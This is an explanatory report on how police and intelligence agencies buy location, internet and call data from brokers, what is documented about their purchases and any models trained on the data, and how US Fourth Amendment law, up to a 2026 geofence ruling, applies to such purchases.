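# Legal limits on governments training AI models with purchased commercial data

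## What governments buy and how it becomes a model

Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services buy personal data from data brokers, firms that collect or purchase information about people and sell it, or access to it, to others. The data includes the recorded movements of phones, logs of internet traffic and profiles of named individuals. An agency would usually need a court order to force a phone company to hand over comparable records, and for location histories in the United States it would generally need a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission. An agency that buys from a broker usually doesn't need a judge's approval. US intelligence agencies call the material commercially available information (CAI), meaning data that anyone, including a government, can buy. Critics call the practice the data broker loophole.

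Governments can also use purchased data to build a behavioural prediction model, which is software that uses records of past conduct to score how likely a person is to do something. This raises the legal questions of what limits the purchase and what limits building the model.

Suppose an agency buys 90 days of location data on one million phones and trains a model on it to score each owner's chance of committing a given offence within a year. This report calls this scenario the example purchase. Each phone contributes 100 points a day, so the file holds 9 billion points. At about 40 bytes a point, it takes up about 360 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. No judge has approved the purchase or the training, and the agency has no reason to suspect more than a handful of the million owners.

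### From a phone to an agency

One point in that file could come from a woman opening a weather app in her kitchen at 7:42 a.m. The app has her permission to use the phone's location, which it needs for a forecast, and it obtains the phone's latitude and longitude. Those coordinates can then reach a broker in two ways.

Brokers get location data partly through code inside apps. Developers routinely build in software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components from other companies, to add functions or earn money. X-Mode, a Virginia broker that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued for unfair practices, wrote an SDK for other firms' apps, according to the FTC's *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024). It also bought data from other aggregators and published two apps of its own, "Drunk Mode" and "Walk Against Humanity". Its basic product was raw data consisting of an advertising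 identifier, a time and a pair of coordinates.

The other way is the advertising auction, or real-time bidding (RTB), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described in March 2026. When an app has an empty advertising slot, an advertising company broadcasts a "bid request" to thousands of potential buyers. The request contains what the company holds on the user, which may include her advertising identifier, GPS coordinates, IP address, inferred interests and the name of the app. The highest bidder shows her an advertisement, but every other recipient gets the same data and can keep it. In a December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, the FTC alleged that the broker Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it lost, which violated the exchanges' terms. The allegation was never tested at trial. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer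 data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions.

In an internal document about a pilot it ran from 2019 to 2021, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledges that the data came from both SDKs and auctions, as EFF notes. Cox (2026) reported on the document in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*.

The 7.42 point now belongs to a broker, who sells it to an aggregator. Gravy Analytics, one of the larger aggregators, collected nothing directly from phone users, according to the FTC's December 2024 complaint *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, which the company settled. It bought from suppliers, some of whom had bought from other suppliers, and claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. That averages about 17 points per phone per day, so the 100 points in the example purchase describe a well-covered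 phone. All 9 billion points would be about half a day's intake. Gravy asked for coordinates to five decimal places, which locates a phone to within about a metre. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the public sector records containing the identifier, the time, the IP address and the name of the app. The chain can include one more firm. Babel Street, a Virginia analytics company, re-hosted Venntel's data behind a map-based search tool called Locate X, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*.

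Each sale takes the data further from what the woman agreed to. One supplier told Gravy that users had opted in to "third[-]party marketing, ad targeting, predictive modeling and analytics". That list does not include government use, but the FTC alleges that Gravy passed the data to Venntel for government customers. Venntel had no process of its own for checking consent and relied on Gravy's.

The data is also worse than the sales material suggests. The industry itself concedes that much traded location data is inaccurate, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a study of the phone-tracking product Webloc by the surveillance research group Citizen Lab. These errors hardly matter for following one person, so long as that person's identifier is in the data, but they matter much more for training a model because the wrong points end up in the training examples. Purchased data also probably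 contains a far larger share of Android phones than the population does, because 96% of US users refused, by EFF's account, after Apple made apps ask before using the advertising identifier in 2021.

### Other records on the market

Location has drawn the most reporting, but brokers sell a good deal else:

- Internet traffic records show which computers connected to which, when, and how much data passed between them. They leave out the content. The US National Security Agency buys information of this kind about Americans, including purely domestic communications, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, a briefing from a law and policy institute in New York.
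- Call records list who rang whom, when and for how long.
- Credit-file and address data includes the identifying lines at the top of a credit report: name, date of birth, present and past addresses.
- Social media collections hold posts, photographs and friend lists. Tangles, the platform to which Webloc is an add-on, covers sites from Facebook to Telegram and the payment service Venmo.
- Licence-plate records give the time and place at which a camera photographed a car.

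These datasets reveal more when combined. For example, an address file can put a name to a phone that spends its nights at that address. ODNI (2024), which oversees US intelligence, has acknowledged that data which seems harmless item by item can raise serious privacy concerns in aggregate once analysts have good enough tools. Even the agencies are unclear about how far they have combined such data. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, summarises an official panel's finding that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercially available information (CAI) they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it.

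### Why an advertising identifier is not anonymity

An advertising identifier is a string of letters and digits that Apple's or Google's software assigns to a phone so that advertisers can recognise the phone across apps. The identifier contains no name, so vendors and agencies have argued that the data is not personal.

The simplest way to identify a phone's owner is to buy the name. Some brokers sell tables that match identifiers to names, postal addresses and phone numbers, and the FTC alleges that Mobilewalla bought phone numbers in clear text alongside identifiers. But a buyer can usually identify the owner without buying the name. A phone's overnight location is its owner's home, and its weekday location is probably the workplace. The example purchase covers 90 days, and Venntel told prospective customers that tracking a "VIP Device" for that long had revealed the user's "bed down location",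 place of work and visits to government buildings, according to the FTC.

*The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*, a 2013 paper from the MIT Media Lab, examined 15 months of location traces from 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and time, were enough to single out 95% of them. The test drew four random points from a person's trace and counted the person as unique if no other trace in the set contained all four. This does not reveal the person's name. Finding it requires knowing four places the person was and when, for example from tagged photographs or from following them for a day.

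Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied three months of phone records on one million people, the same number of people as the example purchase and almost exactly the same length of time. Two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. Another researcher, El Emam, had calculated that four points would single out only 1% in a set of about 20 million traces, which could suggest that people look unique only because the samples are small. But when Farzanehfar and colleagues applied El Emam's method to a 200,000-person sample of their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, and the measured figure was about 70%. For 60 million people, their statistical model gives 93% with four points. They can prove only a lower bound of 22%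 with four points and 87% with five, assuming that people's movements are independent of one another.

Their records gave only the hour and an area of about a square kilometre. GPS data should make people easier to tell apart, so 98% is probably too low for the example purchase. This uniqueness also lets an analyst link one dataset to another. *There goes Wally* (2018) examined such linking by matching anonymous location leaks against the traces of tens of millions of phone users.

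### Training on the example purchase

Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters, its weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. To turn its 9 billion points into examples, the agency first reduces each phone's 9,000 points to a short row of numbers called features. There are established methods for this. *COVID-19 is linked to changes in the time–space dimension of human mobility* used commercial location data on British phones. It estimated each user's home area, a 500-metre square, from where and when the phone stayed put, then counted trips out of that area and measured how widely the user ranged each week. An agency might compute fifty such figures, including trips after midnight, visits to pawnshops and nights spent beside another phone in the file, which would produce a table with a million rows and fifty columns.

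Each row then needs a label, which is the answer the model should have given. The label is 1 if police charged the owner with the offence in the year after the 90 days and 0 if they did not. The location data must be at least a year old for that year to have passed, and Gravy and Venntel offered at least three years of history. Matching labels to rows is harder, because charge files list people and the location file lists identifiers. So in this design the agency must work out which phones belong to the people who were charged, which undoes the anonymity of part of the file before training can start. Because the labels record charges, an offender whom nobody caught is labelled 0.

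The simplest suitable model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Here the x's are one phone's features, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training starts with every weight and the constant at zero, so every phone scores 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one phone with label 1 and a single feature, two trips after midnight per week. Its score is 0.5 and should be 1, so the error is 0.5. The training program multiplies the error by the feature and by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight, which rises from 0 to 0.1. The constant rises by 0.05, and the phone now scores 0.56. A phone with label 0 moves the weight and the constant in the opposite direction. The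 program goes through the million rows repeatedly until the errors stop shrinking. A neural network follows the same procedure with millions of weights and can work from the sequence of points without hand-made features.

At the end, the model gives each owner a score. If 2,000 of the million owners have label 1, the average score is 0.002. A score of 0.02 is ten times the average, but if the model is accurate, 98 of every 100 people with that score will not face a charge within the year.

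The agency has gained fifty-one numbers. It could delete all 9 billion points and still use those numbers to score a phone that was not in the data, given 90 days of that phone's movements. To score the original owners for the coming year, it would need new data on them too.

### Looking up, scoring and training

An agency can use the same file to look people up without training a model. An analyst might search for phones that were within 100 metres of a warehouse on the night it burned, or check where one phone has been since March. Most of Webloc's known functions are lookups like these. Customers search by area or identifier, and the system can send an alert when a monitored phone turns up somewhere new.

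The agency can also run the million rows through a model that somebody else has already trained. This doesn't change the model, but it gives everyone in the file a score, including people no analyst would have asked about. Brokers sell something similar ready-made. Gravy, for example, sorted phones into more than 1,100 groups by the places they had visited, including "Political Activist" and "Likely Republican Voter".

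During training, each row of purchased data slightly changes the model's weights. Rows about people who never did anything wrong matter as much as the others, because the model can't learn what distinguishes offenders without them. Officials never need to look at any individual row, and they can use the finished model on people whose data they didn't buy.

The example purchase therefore has four stages: acquiring the data, retaining it, training the model, and using the scores. Retention can be open-ended. In the *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2022), a privacy form from the US Department of Homeland Security, CBP stated that it would keep the data from its pilot until it could establish a retention schedule. In the United States, the legal limits on the later stages depend mainly on how the agency acquired the data. In Europe, the agency needs a legal basis and a specified purpose at every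 stage.

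## Documented purchases and the models built from them

Acquisition is the best documented of the four stages because purchases produce contracts, invoices and sometimes audits. Training can leave no public record, since an agency needs no new contract to train a model on data it already holds.

### Phone location data

The best-known government buyers of commercial data are Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), all part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The first purchase amounts became public in 2020, when reporters at the Wall Street Journal and Vice reviewed federal contracts.

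| Buyer | Seller | Period | Sum | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | Babel Street (contract including Locate X) | 2017–2018 | about $2 million | Vice |
| ICE | Venntel | 2018 | $190,000 | Wall Street Journal |
| CBP | Venntel, with two other software products | 2019 | $1.1 million | Wall Street Journal |
| CBP | Venntel | 2020 | $476,000 | Vice |

The four together come to less than $4 million, and part of that paid for other software. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the IRS, the federal tax agency, were also customers, according to *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. IRS investigators searched the data for suspects without success, and the drug agency dropped its contract.

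The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained records of what the money bought by suing DHS under the Freedom of Information Act, and it published thousands of pages of them in July 2022. They include spreadsheets of about 336,000 raw location points that CBP had bought from Venntel. One batch held some 113,654 points from three days in 2018, apparently all from one area of the Southwest. Resch reports that the ACLU described the points in the spreadsheets as a small fraction of what CBP could obtain, and the total is far below the 9 billion points in the example purchase. But the spreadsheets show that CBP held raw coordinates in its own files, which an agency needs to train a model.

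Some DHS employees had objected in emails, according to Security Magazine's *DHS purchases of cell phone location data raise privacy concerns* (2022). In 2019 the department's privacy office ordered a halt to projects using Venntel data because nobody had settled the legal and privacy questions, but the purchases continued. Another ACLU release, in January 2026, included part of the department's legal analysis, in which its lawyers argue that the warrant rule for phone-company location records does not apply to purchased data.

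In a September 2023 audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all bought and used phone location data, which the audit calls "commercial telemetry data", without the privacy assessments that federal law and the department's own policy required (DHS OIG, 2023). Much of the published report is blacked out, including most of a passage on what each agency used the data for.

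Villegas Bravo (2024) reviewed the findings for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*. The three agencies ran at least 71,000 queries in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. Agents shared accounts and passwords, no supervisor reviewed their searches, and the agencies had no standard way to record use of the data. One CBP employee used the data to track coworkers. CBP resolved that case "administratively" without asking the vendors for their audit logs, which recorded users' searches. Three years after the Secret Service started using the data, one of its officials didn't know that such logs existed.

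ICE skipped the privacy review because it considered data tied to advertising identifiers anonymous. It sent purchase requests straight to its acquisition office, and no privacy officer had to see them. However, the inspector general found that both ICE and CBP had used the data to link phones to particular people. The Secret Service waited six months for its privacy assessment, then decided that operational need came first and went ahead without one.

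The figure of 71,000 counts only searches. One search might follow a single phone or return every phone that crossed a stretch of desert, so the number of people the agents examined cannot be worked out from the count. The count also would not show whether anyone trained a model, because an analyst could copy a purchased file to another computer and fit a model to it without adding to the number of searches.

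CBP said it had stopped collecting new data but was still using the data it had kept. In a privacy assessment published after the fact, it described its use of the data as an evaluation that ran from December 2018 to 19 September 2023, ten days before the audit's release. EPIC points out that CBP had started collecting the data years before it completed any assessment. ICE told the trade publication FedScoop that it no longer used such data.

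In 2025 ICE signed a contract with Penlink, the company that sells Tangles and Webloc. The office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to the inspector general that ICE had reportedly resumed buying location data before DHS had adopted all of the audit's recommendations. *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open*, a page that tracks the audit, listed the recommendation for a single department-wide policy as still open on 9 September 2026. This means the inspector general had not accepted the matter as closed, though the department may still have safeguards.

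The FBI's position has shifted. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, testified that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, though it had once done so for a national-security pilot. He said it now used a court-authorised process. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, cites that testimony alongside a 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board's staff confirmed that the FBI does not buy "real time continuous location information". That assurance is narrow and would not cover the example purchase, which was a single delivery of past movements.

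In March 2026 Wray's successor, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the FBI does buy commercially available information. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, a presentation for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), add that the FBI uses this information in law enforcement operations. Wyden had asked Patel to promise not to buy Americans' location data, but Patel did not make that promise.

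The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office in 2021 that it bought phone location data, kept the data from American phones in a separate database, and had given staff permission to search that database five times in two and a half years. Although the searches were few, the agency had to hold the whole database to run them. Outside advisers to ODNI warned in a 2022 report that this kind of data could identify everyone who attended a protest, according to Biometric Update.

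### Internet and call records

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), General Paul Nakasone, acknowledged the agency's purchases of internet records in a letter to Wyden dated 11 December 2023. Wyden published the letter in January 2024. Nakasone wrote that the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States. He did not name any sellers or give any prices.

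Purchases by other military buyers are better documented. In 2022 Vice reported that the Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and a Pentagon counterintelligence agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for Augury, a tool from the security firm Team Cymru that searches internet traffic records. Security staff use such records to trace an attack back through the servers that relayed it. The records also show which sites a household's connection has visited.

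The New York Times reported in 2013 on a different kind of arrangement, the Hemisphere programme, in which the White House drug policy office was paying the phone company AT&T to let drug investigators search its call records. The records went back to 1987, and about four billion were being added each day. They covered any call that passed through an AT&T switch, including calls by other companies' customers. AT&T employees sat with the investigators and ran the searches. Investigators supplied a subpoena, a written demand that an agency can issue without a judge.

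Hemisphere continued under the name Data Analytical Services. In November 2023 Wyden said it covered more than a trillion domestic call records a year, and Wired reported that the White House had provided over $6 million for it. The government paid for the search service but still used legal process, weaker than a warrant, to get the results, so Hemisphere was not an ordinary purchase of data.

Hemisphere also tried to predict a suspect's new number after the suspect threw away a phone. AT&T's software looked for numbers with a calling pattern similar to that of the old phone and ranked the candidates. But AT&T ran the software on its own records, and investigators received names and numbers, never the underlying file.

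### Profiles and search platforms

Under the larger contracts, agencies pay to search profiles of named people. In 2022 the FBI contracted for thousands of licences to Babel Street's social media search platform; The Washington Post reported 5,000 licences at up to $27 million. ICE signed with the data company LexisNexis in 2021, and records that an immigrant-rights group obtained the next year show more than 1.2 million searches in seven months. That is about seventeen times the number of location-data searches that the inspector general counted across three agencies in two years.

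ICE's latest agreement of this kind is with Thomson Reuters Special Services, for a platform called CLEAR. EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), an August letter from 29 advocacy groups to two Senate committees, describes it as a multi-year deal. CLEAR combines addresses, telephone and utility records, vehicle registrations, licence-plate sightings, social media activity and location information. A news headline cited in the letter puts the planned contract at $125 million, more than thirty times the combined value of the four location contracts in the table. According to the letter, the contract may cover voter fraud, immigration fraud and national security investigations. All of these details come from press reports, and the letter's purpose is to win votes for a bill that would ban such purchases.

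The Intercept (2025) described documents for a planned single online portal through which 18 intelligence agencies and offices could buy commercial data in bulk, faster and at the best price. One document suggests that agencies outside intelligence and defence would use it too. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told The Intercept that the portal would make it cheap to sidestep privacy protections.

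### How much the US government buys

No one has published a total for federal spending on brokers' data. In 2021 CDT found 30 publicly listed federal awards worth about $86 million altogether. Bowman and Dwyer think this is a very small share, and estimate annual spending at hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions". They don't explain how they reached that estimate, so the $86 million is the firmer number, but it is only a minimum.

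In 2022, ODNI's advisers found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were buying. ODNI has since begun to count, and it released its first public report on the purchases in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) describes the report as short, with new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, some of their uses for it, and some of their spending.

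ODNI's report covers only the intelligence agencies. It excludes CBP, ICE and the Secret Service, the subjects of the 2023 audit, which publish nothing comparable. Sherman complains that the report has widened the gap in openness between intelligence and law enforcement, and he wants Congress to require the same reporting from law enforcement agencies. ODNI's statistics are not a government-wide total, because they omit the buyers with the worst documented record.

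### European buyers

Until 2026, most of the European evidence came from remarks by oversight bodies. In April 2026, Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare reported that at least three Hungarian intelligence services had used Webloc since 2022. Interface calls this the first proof that security agencies in an EU country systematically used advertising location data. VSquare also found that the Hungarian services were trying to build their own system with similar abilities. Austria's interior ministry has bought Tangles but won't disclose whether the Webloc add-on is switched on. A photograph posted on social media shows a training session on both products, supposedly held at the local police's premises in Venice in July 2022.

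The Dutch intelligence oversight body, the CTIVD, reported in 2024 that the intelligence services had acquired several bulk datasets, mostly with tens of millions of data items each and mostly taken from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Interface cites these datasets as an example of material that can come from illegal leaks. In Norway, the parliamentary oversight committee found that the military intelligence service had been buying metadata (records about communications, without their content) from companies, and concluded that the service had no clear legal basis for this. The defence ministry now applies the same procedure to such purchases as to openly available information. In France, the foreign intelligence service asked lawmakers in 2021 for explicit permission to buy internet browsing data, but they have not granted it. It is not known whether the service buys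 such data anyway.

The public record of these purchases is incomplete, partly because of how intelligence oversight works. Interface surveyed intelligence overseers from eleven democracies, and all but one of the delegations said that nobody informs them when a service signs a contract for commercial data. None can delay or block such a contract. Yet reporters at Netzpolitik and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk showed that a buyer could easily get 3.6 billion location points, two-fifths as many as in the example purchase, covering millions of people, including soldiers and intelligence staff.

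### Which records show training

Most of the contracts above could not have supported model training, which requires the underlying records. A licence for Locate X, Webloc or CLEAR lets an analyst search the vendor's system and see results, but the vendor keeps the records. Agencies did hold the records in the cases of CBP's Venntel spreadsheets, the Defense Intelligence Agency's database and the Dutch bulk datasets, but no one has produced evidence that they trained a model on them. Two older cases come closer to documented training.

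**Torch Concepts.** After the attacks of September 2001, Torch Concepts, a small data-analysis company in Huntsville, Alabama, suggested to the US Army that analysing the personal characteristics of people seeking entry to military bases could predict which of them were dangerous. The Army took Torch on for a trial, as a subcontractor to SRS Technologies. Torch needed a large national database, but federal agencies refused to share theirs, and the airlines it approached would not hand over passenger records without the government's backing.

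Torch turned to members of Congress and the Department of Transportation for help. On 30 July 2002 the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wrote to the airline JetBlue, asking it to supply the data. In September JetBlue and Acxiom, a large data broker that handled the airline's records, transferred about five million passenger records to Torch. In October Torch bought more data from Acxiom and merged the two sets. For roughly two-fifths of the passengers, the merged data included Social Security number, occupation, income level, number of children, number of vehicles and whether they owned their home.

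Torch then divided the passengers into groups, which included young middle-income homeowners who had recently moved, older and richer homeowners who had not, and people whose records looked anomalous. In a presentation in early 2003, the company claimed that known terrorists were easy to distinguish from normal JetBlue passengers. Torch derived the groups from the whole file and was not searching for anyone by name, so this was much closer to training a model than to looking up individuals.

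The profile had little predictive value. It was based on comparing only a handful of known airline terrorists with more than a million passengers, and a profile drawn from so few cases will fit them closely whether or not it would fit the next one. Even a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of travellers would have picked out over 10,000 innocent people.

Privacy campaigners found the slides in September 2003. One slide showed a real passenger's Social Security number. JetBlue's chief executive, David Neeleman, admitted that the airline had shared the records without passengers' consent, and several investigations followed.

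The DHS privacy office found in February 2004 that the TSA had never received the data and so had not broken the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal agencies' records about individuals. It criticised the TSA employees who arranged the transfer for disregarding passengers' privacy and the spirit of that law. The Army's inspector general also found no violation, reasoning that the act covers records an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier, and Torch had not looked anybody up. On that reading, the act would not apply to an Army contractor that analysed a million people's records without looking up individuals.

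Passengers sued JetBlue, Torch, Acxiom and SRS, and a federal court in Brooklyn dismissed the whole case in 2005 (*In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation*). The judge held that the federal statute protecting stored electronic communications did not apply because an airline that sells tickets online is not a communications provider. Federal airline law displaced the claims under state consumer statutes. The contract claim failed for lack of economic loss, since the judge saw no support for the idea that one passenger's information had a market value of its own. The Army was not a defendant, and the court did not have to decide whether the government had conducted a search. Neither the investigators nor the judge treated building the profile as legally separate from getting the data.

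**Durham's HART model.** The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is the clearer example of a model trained on purchased data, though that data was only a small part of what went into it. Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, developed it with criminologists at the University of Cambridge. From about 2016, custody officers used it to help decide which arrested people could join a rehabilitation scheme instead of being prosecuted. It predicted whether each person would commit a serious new offence within two years (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or none (low risk).

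HART is a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree assigns a case to one of the three classes based on a series of conditions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 or whether the last arrest was within a year. The forest's prediction is the class that the most trees assign. The developers trained HART's 509 trees on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012, for which they could check what each person had gone on to do.

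A 2018 article by Marion Oswald and colleagues, including two of the model's developers, lists 34 predictors. Twenty-nine describe the suspect's criminal history, and two are based on the suspect's home address. One of the address predictors was a code from Mosaic, a product of the credit-reference company Experian that sorts British households into types by income, age, ethnicity, habits and other characteristics. The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised the Experian purchase in April 2018 and drew attention to type names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". The developers planned to drop one of the two address predictors from the next version.

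Durham police trained a behavioural prediction model partly on commercial data, and officers used its output on real people. But the case differs greatly from the example purchase. Everyone in the training data had been arrested, and the labels and most of the features came from Durham's own custody files. The data it bought was a ready-made category that contained no record of anyone's movements. It is hard to say how much that category changed any individual's result, since address and criminal record overlap.

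In other cases the vendor did the modelling and the police bought only the result. Police in Fresno, California, tried a product called Beware. While officers were on the way to an emergency call, it searched commercial records and social media and gave the people at the address a green, yellow or red threat rating. The city's police never held the data behind the ratings, and the company kept its formula secret.

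The most direct official statement on training by intelligence agencies is again British. An official review of the Investigatory Powers Act, the main British surveillance statute, said in a passage quoted by Interface that the "best data on which to train models" tends to be open, public and "sometimes commercially curated". When the services build models, they "are not interrogating the data to identify individual records of intelligence interest" but learning from the structure of the whole dataset. The reviewers expected the practice to grow. This is a government acknowledgement of training on commercial data, but the passage names no dataset or seller. It also leaves open whether the models predict anything about individuals, so it could describe a translation system as well as a risk score.

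Most of the material from 2025 and 2026 concerns the use of existing models to analyse bought data. ICE has published a request for information asking companies what big-data and advertising-technology products they could offer for investigations. Interface notes that observers have read this as a sign of continued or expanded reliance on bought data. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) argues that the language models the Pentagon licenses from AI companies give it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. A language model can read a bought file, match records that belong to the same person and write a profile, but this is use of a finished model rather than training, however large the file. None of the US contracts, audits or released emails from these two years describes an agency training its own model on location records it had bought.

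## When obtaining someone's records counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Judges first ask whether the government conducted a search. If it did, they ask whether the search was reasonable, which in a criminal investigation generally means that officials had a warrant. If there was no search or seizure, the amendment doesn't restrict the officials, even if they had no warrant or suspicion.

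An analyst who types a query into Locate X is searching in the everyday sense, but in Fourth Amendment law police can conduct a search just by obtaining records. They did so in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about two hours of phone location data that the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. The decision builds on a line of cases that began in 1967. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century.

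### The privacy test and the third-party doctrine

Early Fourth Amendment cases depended on whether officials had physically trespassed on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a phone booth and recorded Charles Katz placing bets. The Court held that the agents had conducted a search even though they never entered the booth, because the amendment "protects people, not places". The test that courts still use comes from a separate opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Someone who shuts the door of a phone booth meets both conditions, while a burglar who expects privacy in the house he has broken into meets only the first.

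The third-party doctrine limits this test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents had obtained a suspect's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank, and the Court held that they had not conducted a search. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. The customer gave the information to the bank voluntarily.
2. Bank employees saw it in the ordinary course of business.
3. A person who reveals his affairs to someone else takes the risk that the other party will pass them to the government.
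4. He therefore can't reasonably expect privacy in the records, and the government doesn't conduct a search by obtaining them.

The Court added that the customer takes this risk even if he assumed the bank would use the information only for a limited purpose.

*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a home telephone. The suspect could not make a call without giving the phone company the number, but the Court held that callers know this and so hand the numbers over voluntarily. On that view, anyone who chooses to use a service voluntarily shares the information it needs.

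The same reasoning would put the entire example purchase outside the Fourth Amendment. The woman who checked the weather in her kitchen let the app read her location, so she would have taken the risk that the company would pass it on, even though she only wanted a forecast.

### How location became different

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper. The Court found no search because anyone could have seen the car on the public road. It warned, however, that different principles might apply to more sophisticated tracking.

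In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. Five justices held that this was a search because the police had trespassed on the vehicle. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term GPS tracking also invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Before GPS trackers, police rarely had the resources to follow a car for long, so people could reasonably assume that nobody was recording all their movements. But no company held the records in *Jones*, and the decision left the third-party doctrine intact.

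The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of a suspect's cell-site records, which show when a phone connected to which mast. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, and it rejected the argument that it was not one because police had only inferred his location from the records.

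The Court gave two reasons for not applying *Miller* and *Smith*. First, a log of someone's movements reveals far more than cheques or dialled numbers do. Second, phone owners don't share their location in any normal sense of the word, because the phone creates the records automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without one. Because of the second reason, the first step of *Miller* doesn't apply to these records.

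*Carpenter* did not overrule the older cases. Chief Justice John Roberts called the ruling narrow, and the Court left several questions open, including how the ruling applies to records covering less than seven days and to collection for foreign affairs or national security. The question about foreign affairs and national security matters here because many buyers of commercial data are intelligence agencies.

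### Chatrie: two hours of location data

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but camera footage showed the robber apparently talking on a phone, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a virtual boundary at a given time. Google had the data because more than 500 million people had turned on Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

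Google first gave police an hour of records, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the boundary, still without names. Police then picked three users, including Okello Chatrie, and Google named them.

The federal appeals court split seven to seven on whether obtaining Google's records was a search. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that it was. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan reasoned that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Google's records.

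| | Carpenter | Chatrie | Example purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 7 days | 2 hours | 90 days |
| Points per day | 101 | about 720 | 100 |
| Precision | an area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | about 20 metres | coordinates written to about a metre, with many errors |
| People covered | one known suspect | 19, then 9 | one million |
| Holder of the records | phone company | Google | data broker |

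That comes to about 700 points for Carpenter, 60 for Chatrie and 9,000 for each phone in the example purchase.

The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip can reveal a great deal if it is to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. The Court has never measured a search by how much it turned up. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Police had also chosen their two hours from a database that held everything, so the short extract was no real limit on their power. A fixed allowance would also encourage evasion. If six hours of records did not count as a search, an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

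The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied that whether police conducted a search can't depend on what they find, because they can't know that in advance. There is now no minimum duration for location records, so an agency can't avoid the question of whether it conducted a search by buying records that cover only one afternoon.

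The government also argued that Chatrie had given his data away by switching on an optional feature that, by its estimate, only about a third of account holders used. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned Android owners that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often Google would record their location or that the government might get the data. She also objected more broadly that almost everything on a smartphone needs some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photograph, and that people don't share their private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

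This reasoning closely fits the woman's weather app, since Kagan lists weather apps among those that depend on location. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, applies the ruling to the Starbucks app and concludes that police would normally need a warrant for its location data too.

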